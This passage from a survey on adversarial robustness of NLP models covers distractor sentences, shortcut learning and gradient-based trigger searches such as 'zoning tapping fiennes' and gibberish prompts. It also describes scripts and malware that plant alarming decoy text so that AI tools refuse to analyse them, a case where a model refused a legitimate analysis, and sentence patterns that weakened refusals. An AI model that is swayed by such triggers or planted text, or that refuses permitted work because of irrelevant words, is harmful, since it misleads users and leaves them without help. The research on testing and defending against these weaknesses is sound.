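The middle row repeats Jia and Liang's result, and the bottom row shows that the problem can largely be fixed. Varying the distractor's position in training mattered far more than varying the fake answers. When Wang and Bansal varied the fake answers but always put the distractor last, the model scored 79.54 in testing with the distractor at the end and 51.96 with it at the start. When they varied the position but kept a fixed list of fake answers, switching to a new list in testing lowered its score by less than four points.

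Wang and Bansal also thought that the model lacked some of the information it needed. Words with opposite meanings, such as "domestic" and "foreign", appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. For each word in the passage and question, they gave the model two extra inputs, which marked whether a synonym or an antonym of it appeared in the other text. By themselves, these inputs raised the AddSent score only from 42.45 to 44.60, presumably because ordinary SQuAD examples rarely penalize a model for ignoring antonyms. Combined with the varied distractors, they brought the score to 78.91 and recovered the point or so that the model had lost on ordinary questions after retraining. About a third of the remaining errors came from the distractor, while nearly two-thirds were on questions that the model got wrong even without it.

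However, the distractors in both training and testing all came from the AddSent recipe. The model learned to tell a sentence that answers the question from one that differs by a changed name or an antonym. Wang and Bansal hoped their method would also work against other kinds of inserted text, but they did not test this.

### Later models on the same kind of test

The sixteen systems of 2017 learned to answer questions almost entirely from SQuAD. From 2018 on, developers first trained a transformer on a large amount of general text and then on SQuAD. This *pretraining* raised scores on both the ordinary test and AddSent. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) collects scores for two such models, BERT-Base and XLNet-Base. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020) tests larger ones, including RoBERTa.

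Researchers have paid less attention to general language models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested several of OpenAI's models on SQuAD passages with AddSentDiverse distractors. The newest results for AddSent itself are in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026), which used ELECTRA, a family of small transformers from 2020.

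| Model | Source of the scores | Test | Measure | No distractor | With distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | Bowman | AddSent | F1 | 81 | 39 |
| BERT-Base (2018) | Bowman | AddSent | F1 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base (2019) | Bowman | AddSent | F1 | 89 | 69 |
| RoBERTa-Large (2019) | Aspillaga and colleagues | AddSent | Exact match | 85.8 | 61.5 |
| ELECTRA-base (2020) | Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh | AddSent | Exact match | 85.5 | 68.9 |
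| text-davinci-003 (2022) | Ye and colleagues | AddSentDiverse | F1 | 89.6 | 68.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (2023) | Ye and colleagues | AddSentDiverse | F1 | 80.7 | 58.0 |

The highest AddSent score for a model not trained on distractor sentences seems to be 75.5 F1, from *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020). The model was a RoBERTa-Large whose pretraining included small changes to the word vectors, designed to cause errors. These changes added only 3.4 points, so an ordinary RoBERTa-Large scores about 72.

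Gibberish had lost much of its effect by then. Aspillaga and colleagues found that AddAny strings lowered RoBERTa's exact-match score from 85.8 to 77.3 at worst, and AddCommon strings lowered it only to 84.3. But they used the old strings, built against Match-LSTM and BiDAF, and such strings had never transferred well between models. A new search aimed at RoBERTa might have lowered its score far more.

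A model with a higher average score isn't necessarily less confident in its remaining errors. Aspillaga and colleagues describe a question about which company took over Edison Machine Works. The answer is General Electric, and the distractor was a sentence about Stark Industries taking over something called "Calpine Device Well". BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa all answered "Stark Industries". RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three on ordinary questions, gave this answer a probability of 99.9%, whereas XLNet gave it 43.3%. This is a single example that the researchers picked by hand.

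Averages on this test can also understate the effect of a distractor, because many examples don't contain one. AddSent returns the original passage if it can't change any word of the question, or if the crowdworkers reject every version of the sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) reports the two groups separately for a small ELECTRA model. The model got 45.3% of the answers exactly right on passages with a distractor and 74.7% on the rest, for an overall score of 62.7%. These scores imply that about two in five examples had a distractor.

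### Bowman's objection

By 2022 Jia and Liang's paper had become a standard citation for the claim that language systems are brittle. Bowman objected that many of the papers citing it never mentioned which systems had failed. One award-winning paper from 2020 cited it to support the claim that, on unfamiliar kinds of input, the behavior of "current deep learning systems" is "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". But the systems Jia and Liang tested came before modern pretraining, and the one with the best ordinary score made about twice as many errors on AddSent as XLNet-Base did two years later. Bowman knew of no scores for the best models of his own time, and argued that there was no reason to expect them to fail as often as the 2017 systems, or in the same way.

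He calls this *underclaiming*, and thinks it gets worse when research is slow to cover new models. In a random sample of ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, all about pretrained models, he found none that covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five that covered only BERT. Readers of such papers will compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of systems two or three years older.

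Bowman accepts that hype is a problem, but he doesn't think that understating what systems can do corrects it. If researchers tell a company that its system understands nothing, and the company can see that the system works, it will have less reason to listen when they warn that the system is biased. Underclaiming also leaves people less prepared for what more capable systems will do. He suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

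Bowman points out that if people collect only questions that a given model gets wrong, the model will score zero on the collection however good it is. He is describing datasets whose writers keep trying questions until the model fails, but Jia and Liang's AddAny does much the same with strings of words, so BiDAF's score of 2.7 is little evidence of how well it reads in general. The criticism applies much less to AddOneSent, which picks its sentence without querying the model and still lowered the scores of the four main systems by between 29 and 34 points each.

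The scores published since then support Bowman only in part. On AddSent, the ReasoNet ensemble lost 42 points and XLNet-Base lost 20, so the problem had shrunk by half in two years. But the two newest models that Ye and colleagues tested in 2023, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, lost 22 and 23 points, while the earlier text-davinci-001 lost about 20. Ye and colleagues concluded that robustness on this task had not improved much between generations. The comparison with XLNet is rough, since the distractors were of a different type and the GPT models saw three worked examples instead of training on SQuAD. Without any examples the GPT models scored much lower, partly because gpt-3.5-turbo tended to reply in whole sentences, which F1 penalizes even when they contain the answer. Still, the 2023 losses show that Bowman's point, made in 2022, did not mean the problem would soon disappear.

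The habit he complained of has continued. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating robustness tests automatically, lists Jia and Liang's study under earlier work on the robustness of large language models, though none of the sixteen systems in that study was a large language model. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh cite the study as evidence that transformers are vulnerable, though none of the sixteen was a transformer. Their own experiments show that the claim is true of the models they studied.

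Those models are very small by current standards. ELECTRA-base has 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, while GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh raised ELECTRA-base's exact-match score on AddSent to 89.9 by training it on AddSent examples, but that score is probably too high. AddSent's examples all come from the same 1,000 SQuAD questions, many of which appear several times with different distractors. The paper analyses errors on 3,560 examples and uses 1,779, almost exactly half, for training. If the split was random, the training data included the correct answers to many of the test questions.

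A related test included a stronger model, GPT-4. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) gave it questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and added invented but plausible paragraphs that led to a different answer. With two such paragraphs, GPT-4's F1 score fell from 87.1 to 79.9, and with four it fell from 91.1 to 77.0. GPT-4 was less affected than the other models in the study. The test used only 250 questions because of the cost.

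Nobody seems to have published AddSent or AddAny scores for any leading model of 2025 or 2026. Bowman had noticed that such gaps appear because developers make sure each new generation of models repeats the successes of the last, but few people check whether it also repeats the failures. Running the old test now would not settle much, because the questions and distractors have been public since 2017 and may well be in a current model's training data. A better test would need new passages, with new distractors written for them.

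## Confident answers to scrambled, shortened and nonsensical text

Jia and Liang's retrained BiDAF learned by accident to ignore the last sentence of a passage. Most shortcuts arise this way, and ordinary training data is full of them even without an adversary. A model that relies on shortcuts may keep its answer and its confidence after someone shuffles the words or deletes nearly all of them.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

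Suppose a model learns to tell favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones using 500 examples of each. Because of how people collected the reviews, the word "parking" happens to appear in 450 of the unfavourable ones and only 50 of the favourable ones. A rule that labels reviews mentioning parking as unfavourable and the rest as favourable gets 900 of the 1,000 right without any understanding of what the reviewers thought of the food.

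Training a classifier usually means minimising its average *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A model that has learned nothing gives each label 50%, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that has learned only about "parking", and gives 90% to the label the word suggests, has an average loss of

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

So one word removes more than half of the loss. Learning to read the reviews would remove more, but that is harder, and in the meantime the model combines the word with whatever it can learn from the content. Suppose it can judge the content correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of the word. The evidence then adds up as it does in a spam filter, with the content contributing $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ and the word contributing $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$. When the two disagree, the model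 minimises its average loss by following the word. It will label a glowing review that mentions parking as unfavourable, even if it has judged the content correctly. It will follow the content instead only once it can judge the content correctly more than 90% of the time.

A test set collected in the same way won't reveal any of this, because "parking" works there too. The parking rule would score zero on a test made up only of the exceptions. If someone submits the single word "parking" as a review, the model will classify it as unfavourable with 90% confidence. The training set contained no meaningless reviews, so training never penalised the model for being confident about one.

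Real data can be just as lopsided. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a premise implies any sentence built from its own words. In the training set of MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, 2,158 examples support that assumption and 261 contradict it, so it holds in about 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them by adding a second shortcut about negation without giving up the first.

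McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, in which half of the examples break the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, using only nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model couldn't find the answer by spotting an implausible sentence such as "the book read the student". They tested four models, including BERT, then among the best at this task. All four scored well on MNLI, but on HANS they were nearly perfect where the rules gave the right answer and mostly below 10% where they didn't. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were consistently applying a wrong rule rather than just being confused by unfamiliar sentences.

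Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish a verb's subject from its object, yet it got 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy and colleagues concluded that the training data was largely responsible, because it did little to train BERT to use this distinction.

### Deleted words and empty phrases

A year earlier, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had asked how much of a question a model needs. Their method, *input reduction*, scores each word by how much the model's confidence in its original answer $y$ would fall without it:

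$$\text{importance of } w = P(y \mid \text{full text}) - P(y \mid \text{text without } w)$$

where $w$ is the word and $P$ is the model's probability. (In practice they estimated these scores from gradients, which is much faster.) The procedure deletes the lowest-scoring word, scores the rest again, and continues for as long as the model's answer stays the same. To find the shortest version, they also tried deleting words that were nearly the lowest.

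Input reduction can remove the key words of a question without changing the model's answer. In a SQuAD example, the model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with "Colorado Springs experiments". When input reduction cut the question down to "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks: SQuAD, an inference dataset called SNLI, and questions about photographs. The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on the photograph questions. People did much worse on the reduced texts. Their F1 score on SQuAD fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the photograph questions fell from 76% to 41%. When workers had to choose between a reduced text and one with the same number of words left at random, they chose each about half the time.

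The order in which input reduction deletes words shows where the model misread the question. One passage said that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The model correctly answered a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, but input reduction removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, yet the model's confidence barely changed.

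These models had no way to decline to answer. A span extractor has to return some span from the passage, and if the question is just "did", the likeliest span is as good as any. Its confidence could still have dropped, however. The effect also wasn't specific to one network. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI examples to a model of a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

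In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) added words instead. They first used a technique called integrated gradients to find which question words a model's answer depended on. For a network that answered questions about photographs, these were mostly words like "what", "how" and "many". It answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were and when asked how spherical they were. The network kept 44% of its original accuracy when all the words were removed from every question, and more than half when only the word "color" was kept in questions that contained it.

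Mudrakarta and colleagues also tested Neural Programmer, which answered questions about tables by choosing a series of operations, such as taking the first row or the largest value. Some of its choices depended on small words. "Not", for example, made it more likely to choose operations for the next row, the last row or the smallest value. So the researchers added phrases to the questions that contained such words but no request for information. Without these phrases, the program's accuracy was 33.5%.

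| Phrase | Accuracy with phrase after the question | Accuracy with phrase before it |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 10.0% | 20.6% |
| "in not many words" | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| "if its all the same" | 18.7% | 21.8% |
| "one way or another" | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| "please answer" | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| "do you know" | 29.5% | 31.2% |

The paper's best-known figure is that the first four phrases together cut accuracy to 3.3%. The phrases were tried one at a time, and the program answered only 3.3% of the questions correctly every time. This is a harsh way to count, since each extra phrase can only lower the score, and even the two polite phrases at the bottom of the table bring it down to 27.1%. Still, most of the drop depended on which words the phrases contained. The photograph network showed the same pattern. Counted the same way, its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 19% with three phrases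 built from words it relied on, and to 46.9% with three built from other words.

Relying on words like "how" and "not" made these networks both overstable and oversensitive. The same analysis helps explain why AddSent works. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 of its distractors on a stronger SQuAD model. Distractors fooled the model 37% of the time when they lacked a noun or adjective that it had relied on heavily in the question, and 60% of the time otherwise.

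### Shuffled sentences

Readers can't tell who called whom from words like "lawyer" and "judge" unless the words are in order. Two papers from 2021 tested how much word order affected models of BERT's generation.

In *UnNatural Language Inference* (2021), Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues made 100 versions of each inference example, shuffling both sentences so that no word kept its place. RoBERTa-Large got 90.6% of the original MNLI pairs right. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the right label to at least one shuffled version. This widely cited figure is nearly meaningless by itself, because with three labels and 100 attempts, a model guessing at random would succeed at least once on practically every pair.

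A better measure is how often the model still gave the right label to a shuffled pair, counting only pairs it had labelled correctly before shuffling. For RoBERTa-Large this was 70.7%, about twice what guessing would give. A model that ignored word order would score 100%, so RoBERTa made some use of order, but not much. InferSent, an older network, came closer to ignoring order, at 84.2%. The effect also appears in Chinese, where RoBERTa scored 72.6% on one dataset.

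*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) sorted the words of each hypothesis alphabetically. "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and a smaller RoBERTa still predicted that the premise implied it, with a probability of 0.97, down from 0.99. Across MNLI it kept 79% of its predictions, at an average confidence of about 95%. On four other datasets, which covered inference, sentiment and whether two texts mean the same thing, it kept between 81% and 88%. Larger models did no better. BERT's large version kept 69.0% of its predictions and its base version 67.1%, averaged over all the ways the study corrupted the MNLI text.

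Sinha and colleagues argue that a shuffled sentence has no truth conditions, so nothing can follow from it or contradict it. In their view, a sensible model would either call every shuffled pair neutral or spread its probability evenly across the labels. That seems too strict, because a person who receives "a no there beginning clear is end and" can often guess the original sentence and answer about that. Sinha and colleagues found some sign of this in the transformers too, which kept the right label more often when a shuffle left words next to the parts of speech that usually surround them.

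People were much worse than the models at labelling mangled text. Gupta and colleagues had workers reconstruct 450 mangled inference examples as best they could, and the workers chose the right label 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact examples. Some of the mangled examples had words dropped or repeated, so they were more damaged than a shuffled sentence. Two experts who labelled shuffled pairs for Sinha and colleagues got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa got 100% on the same pairs, but only because the researchers had picked pairs that it got right.

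Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa for MNLI only on shuffled examples, then tested it on normal sentences. It reached about 97% of the accuracy of a model trained on normal examples. (Shuffling the far larger body of text used in pretraining is a separate experiment.) Most MNLI pairs evidently don't require word order. This weakens the case against the models somewhat, because ignoring word order isn't a mistake when it doesn't affect the answer. HANS is a stronger test because its answers depend on word order, and BERT failed that test as well.

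All of these models are old and small, and each learned one narrow task from one dataset. Bowman's warning applies here, so their scores can't stand in for a current model's. But the models do show a mechanism that later researchers have looked for in general language models.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a shortcut that doesn't depend on any particular word. A *syntactic template* is the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. The meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template. Shaib and colleagues report that a model they trained answered "France" to both.

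Their explanation is that some templates turn up mainly with certain subjects, or *domains*. If questions about geography tend to take one grammatical form and questions about food another, the form predicts the subject, and a model can use it to decide what kind of answer to give. In their terms, a template $\tau$ is a potential shortcut for a domain $d$ when it is much more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

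$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau)$$

To see whether a model relies on this, they compare its answers to five versions of a prompt.

| Version | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "Where is Paris located?" | Original | Original |
| Synonym | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | "Where is Paris undefined?" | Kept | Broken |
| Disfluent | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | Kept | Broken |
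| Paraphrase | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | Changed | Kept |

The test is then repeated with a template from another domain. A model that understands the request should do well on the exact, synonym and paraphrase versions with either template, and should stop answering "France" when the prompt no longer has that meaning. A model that has memorised that Paris goes with France will answer "France" every time. A model that relies on the template should keep answering "France" to broken prompts in the familiar form, and do much worse on sensible prompts in the other domain's form.

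Nobody can control what a finished model has already read, so Shaib and colleagues created the correlation themselves. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or who wrote a book, and gave each type of fact its own single template. They kept the wording neutral, so that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. They used the resulting 21,606 examples to further train OLMo-2, an openly published family of language models, in three sizes from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, first with the template for that type of fact and then with one from another domain.

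| Version of the prompt | 1B, own / borrowed | 7B, own / borrowed | 13B, own / borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% / 42% | 92% / 51% | 94% / 40% |
| Synonym | 91% / 40% | 91% / 43% | 93% / 42% |
| Antonym | 90% / 41% | 90% / 49% | 93% / 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% / 25% | 22% / 27% | 13% / 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% / 44% | 75% / 63% | 84% / 50% |

The antonym row is the clearest evidence, because replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference to the models as long as the template stayed the same. The 13-billion-parameter model handled paraphrases better than the smallest one, but its performance fell about as much when it got a borrowed template. Versions of the models without instruction tuning behaved similarly.

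The effect in the disfluent row is weaker than the Paris example suggests. When random words filled the template, the models mostly stopped giving the expected answer, and the largest model gave it only 13% of the time. So a familiar grammatical form was usually not enough to produce the expected answer when the words were complete nonsense.

The results from the borrowed templates are also hard to interpret, because the wording was so neutral that the model had little except the template to indicate which fact was wanted. For example, a place has an "established relationship" with its country, its river and its football club. A person who had studied these examples might well learn to rely on the form of the sentence too. The experiment therefore shows that language models readily learn a link between grammar and subject when one exists, and that this link can outweigh the meaning of individual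 words, but not that they prefer grammar when the wording makes the request clear.

Shaib and colleagues next tested ordinary models on ordinary wording. They took a set of tweets to classify by sentiment and a set of inference problems from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that formats existing datasets with a fixed set of templates. OLMo-2-7B had certainly trained on this material. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick speculative because it is unknown whether those models had also trained on it.

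| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, disfluent | Inference, synonym | Inference, disfluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% / 48% | 15% / 14% | 61% / 46% | 33% / 31% |
| GPT-4o | 69% / 36% | 50% / 50% | 44% / 21% | 89% / 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% / 44% | 25% / 44% | 53% / 22% | 63% / 50% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% / 33% | 83% / 56% | 84% / 81% | 60% / 56% |

The first number in each cell is for "in-domain" templates and the second is for "cross-domain" ones. OLMo-2 and both GPT models lost between 15 and 56 points on synonyms. Llama's scores hardly changed on the inference problems, which Shaib and colleagues took as a sign that it had memorised the examples.

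These figures have a serious problem because of how the study sorted the templates. Nobody knew which template each model had seen with which example, so Shaib and colleagues inferred it from the model's answers. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if it answered incorrectly. But a model that fails on one wording will probably also fail when a few words change to synonyms, whatever the cause of the failure. We would therefore expect lower cross-domain scores from any model that finds some instructions harder to follow than others. The groups may also have been tiny, since Llama's in-domain scores on the tweets are all multiples of one sixth and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth.

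GPT-4o's results on the inference problems are odd in another way, because it was right 89% of the time when random words filled the in-domain templates but 44% when sensible synonyms did. Both versions still included the problem, so GPT-4o may have guessed what the garbled instruction was for. That would be a fairly intelligent response to nonsense. It also doesn't fit the theory that GPT-4o relied on a learned template, because the score stayed high with cross-domain templates too.

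The main evidence for syntactic shortcuts is therefore the OLMo-2 training experiment. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might have time to detect nonsensical questions. They also found that sentence patterns from an unrelated kind of task could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests, so the correlation may affect safety as well as accuracy.

### Alarming names in a web script

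In a case from October 2026, irrelevant words caused an AI model to refuse a request. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes how a pseudonymous programmer crawled 10,000 websites for scripts that identify visitors by small differences in how their browsers draw graphics. One script contained functions whose names suggested that they calculated lethal doses of poison. These names had nothing to do with browsers, and a programmer can give a function any name without changing what it does. veritas concluded that the names were decoys meant to stop AI models from helping anyone work out what the script did.

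The misleading names in the script worked on at least some models. When veritas asked OpenAI's Astra to untangle the script and explained that the names were deliberately misleading, Astra refused, citing the risks of biological research. It refused again under a setting called Daybreak Blue. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 untangled the script when given the same prompt. The names may not be the only reason for the refusals, since the script also contained a long invisible passage with demands for dangerous information and mentions of topics that China censors.

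The refusal alone doesn't show whether it came from Astra or from a separate safety filter, and the difference matters for judging what Astra understood. A filter is a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a model. If a filter reacted to alarming words, it made roughly the same mistake as the spam filter, and Astra might have understood the script had it been allowed to answer. If Astra itself refused, it gave more weight to a few function names than to a correct explanation of why they were there. That may not be a failure of reading, because someone with bad intentions could offer the same explanation. Researchers could distinguish these cases by renaming the functions, removing the hidden passage, and running the same model with and without its filter.

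Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) describes an alarming comment that had no function in the code, which attackers had apparently added to make AI tools stop analysing the malware.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct way to remove a shortcut is to add training examples that contradict it. In the restaurant data, 900 reviews fit the parking rule and 100 don't. Adding 200 more exceptions, such as favourable reviews that mention parking, would reduce the rule's accuracy from 90% to 75%, and it would take 800 to make the word useless. Ideally, each new example is a *contrast example*, a copy of an existing one with a small change that reverses the correct label, so that only that change can explain the new label. McCoy and colleagues found that adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe. But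 such examples remove only the shortcut they were written to contradict, and a careless set can easily introduce another, as happened with Jia and Liang's retrained network.

A second approach teaches models to be unsure about nonsense. Feng and colleagues trained their models further, rewarding high *entropy*, meaning evenly spread probabilities, on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. The shortest question that still got the answer about Tesla's money grew from "did" to "spend Astor money on ?", and confidence in that answer fell to 0.52. The average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, though on SNLI the average grew only from 1.5 to 2.2. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement, so the nonsense had to be of the kind that fooled the model.

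Sinha and colleagues did the same with shuffled sentences. Beforehand, RoBERTa gave the right label to at least one shuffled version of 98% of MNLI pairs. Afterwards it did so for only 33%, with no loss of accuracy on intact pairs. Giving every shuffled pair the same label would also score about a third, so the model had probably learned to recognise shuffled text and treat it all alike.

Gupta and colleagues compared several methods on MNLI, where the untreated model scored 87.3%.

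| Method | Accuracy on normal examples | Nonsense recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Reject any input on which confidence is low | 83.4% | 58.0% |
| Train for high entropy on nonsense, then reject as above | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| Train with "invalid" as an extra label | 85.4% | 97.1% |

They also tried three standard ways of making a model's confidence match its accuracy, and none made a real difference. The extra label caught the most nonsense but lowered scores on normal examples by about two points. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, also trained models to mark shuffled text as invalid, and report that this made the models significantly more sensitive to word order on a range of tasks.

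However, recognising a scrambled sentence is a different skill from using word order to understand an intact one. "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" are both grammatical, so a model could reject every scrambled sentence and still treat these two as equivalent.

To reduce shortcuts based on grammar, Shaib and colleagues recommend training data with more varied sentence patterns within each subject, though they did not measure how much this would help. Such variety can be hard to achieve even on purpose. *CausalFlip* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, arranged its questions so that a model relying on similar wording should get the answers wrong. Language models might still have been exploiting turns of phrase, so *CausalFlip* added a second phrasing of each type of question to reduce the problem.

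Someone also has to notice a shortcut before anyone can write examples against it. *UNMASK* (2026) does part of this with the language model GPT-4o, which searches labelled examples for patterns that correlate with a label but aren't logically necessary for it. These patterns then have to pass a causal check, because a classifier doesn't necessarily use every pattern in the data.

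## Nonsense strings found by automated search

A researcher has to suspect a shortcut before testing for it, but an automated search can find words that exploit a shortcut that no one has identified. Jia and Liang's AddAny did this slowly, by trying words one at a time. Someone with access to the model's weights can search much faster and cover the whole vocabulary.

### Ranking every token at once

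Swapping one token for another replaces its vector $e$ with a different vector $e'$. Let $L$ be the loss for the label that the searcher wants, so that the aim is to lower $L$. The gradient, $\nabla_e L$, lists how fast $L$ changes as each number in $e$ changes. For small changes,

$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e' - e)\cdot\nabla_e L$$

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear. The best replacement is the token that makes the dot product on the right most negative.

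Suppose vectors have only two entries and the current token, "the", has the vector (1, 0). Suppose also that the loss is 4 and the gradient is (2, −1).

| Candidate | Vector | Change from "the" | Dot product with gradient | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "movie" | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 6 |
| "tapping" | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| "zoning" | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | −2 − 1 = −3 | 1 |

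"Zoning" ranks first, but this prediction may be wrong because the actual loss follows a curve and changing a word is a large jump. The search therefore runs the model on the few best candidates and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. If the loss were 2.5 for "zoning" and 1.8 for "tapping", it would keep "tapping". It then moves to the next position and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

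### Universal triggers

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used this method to look for *triggers*, short strings that cause the same error in many inputs. They started from "the the the" and averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, so that the search favoured words that worked on all of them.

For sentiment, they used a film review classifier and banned words that express an opinion, such as "amazing". For inference, they added one word to the start of the hypothesis.

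| Examples | Trigger | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Negative reviews | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Premise implies hypothesis | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.03% |
| Premise neither implies nor contradicts it | "nobody" | 84.6% | 0.5% |
| Premise contradicts hypothesis | "joyously" | 86.3% | 73.3% |

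The inference figures are for one model, ESIM. The search used only ESIM and a second model, but the triggers it found also lowered a third model's accuracy on the implied hypotheses by 90 points on average, slightly more than for the other two. The third model used a different kind of word vector.

The triggers transferred because all three models had learned the same shortcut. In SNLI, the dataset they were trained on, "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues could skip the search and pick words from a list of such associations. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut one model's accuracy on implied hypotheses to below 4%. Triggers worked less well on contradictions, probably because these models detect implication by word overlap, and a fixed trigger can't share words with every premise.

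On SQuAD, the aim was to make a model return a chosen answer. Placing a trigger containing "new york" at the start of the passage made BiDAF give exactly that answer to 46.7% of "where" questions. The same trigger succeeded on only 5.9% with a version of BiDAF that used different word vectors, but a trigger built against two copies of the original BiDAF succeeded on 30.7%. In the paper's best-known SQuAD result, a trigger made the version with different word vectors answer 72% of "why" questions with a violent phrase. Wallace and colleagues had shortened that trigger by checking which token removals helped on that same model. The full trigger succeeded on 49.7% of questions there and on 31.6% with the original BiDAF.

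Word associations explain the SQuAD triggers less well. The trigger for "why" questions did contain "because", the word most associated with their answers. But strings that Wallace and colleagues built from such words did little better than the chosen answer alone. BiDAF also relied heavily on the type of question. When the researchers cut each question down to "who", "when" or "where", the triggers succeeded every time.

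### Gibberish that produces a chosen sentence

Language models generate text, so a search can target a whole sentence instead of a label. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) found that many ordinary prompts have an unintelligible counterpart that leads to similar output, even on other models. For example, several models are more likely to give information about star formation after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after "What leads to the creation of new stars?"

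In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied such strings on two families of open chat models from 2023, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. They took 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 first sentences of corporate emails. For each text, they searched for 20 tokens that would make the model produce that text word for word.

| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails |
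|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

Short targets were much easier. For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA-2-7B, but for targets longer than 22 tokens the rates fell below 20% and 10%. When the target was itself a random string, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. So these prompts work best for text to which the model already assigns a high probability, and can't make it write just anything.

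The successful prompts look random but contain traces of their targets. The string that produced "Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis" includes "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". On average, about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in its target. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "ipedia", which appeared in none of the targets, so the search had found tokens that indicate what kind of text should follow. LLaMA-2-7B assigned the prompts' tokens probabilities as low as those of tokens in random strings, but its internal vectors for the prompts formed a group separate from those for random strings and for normal prompts.

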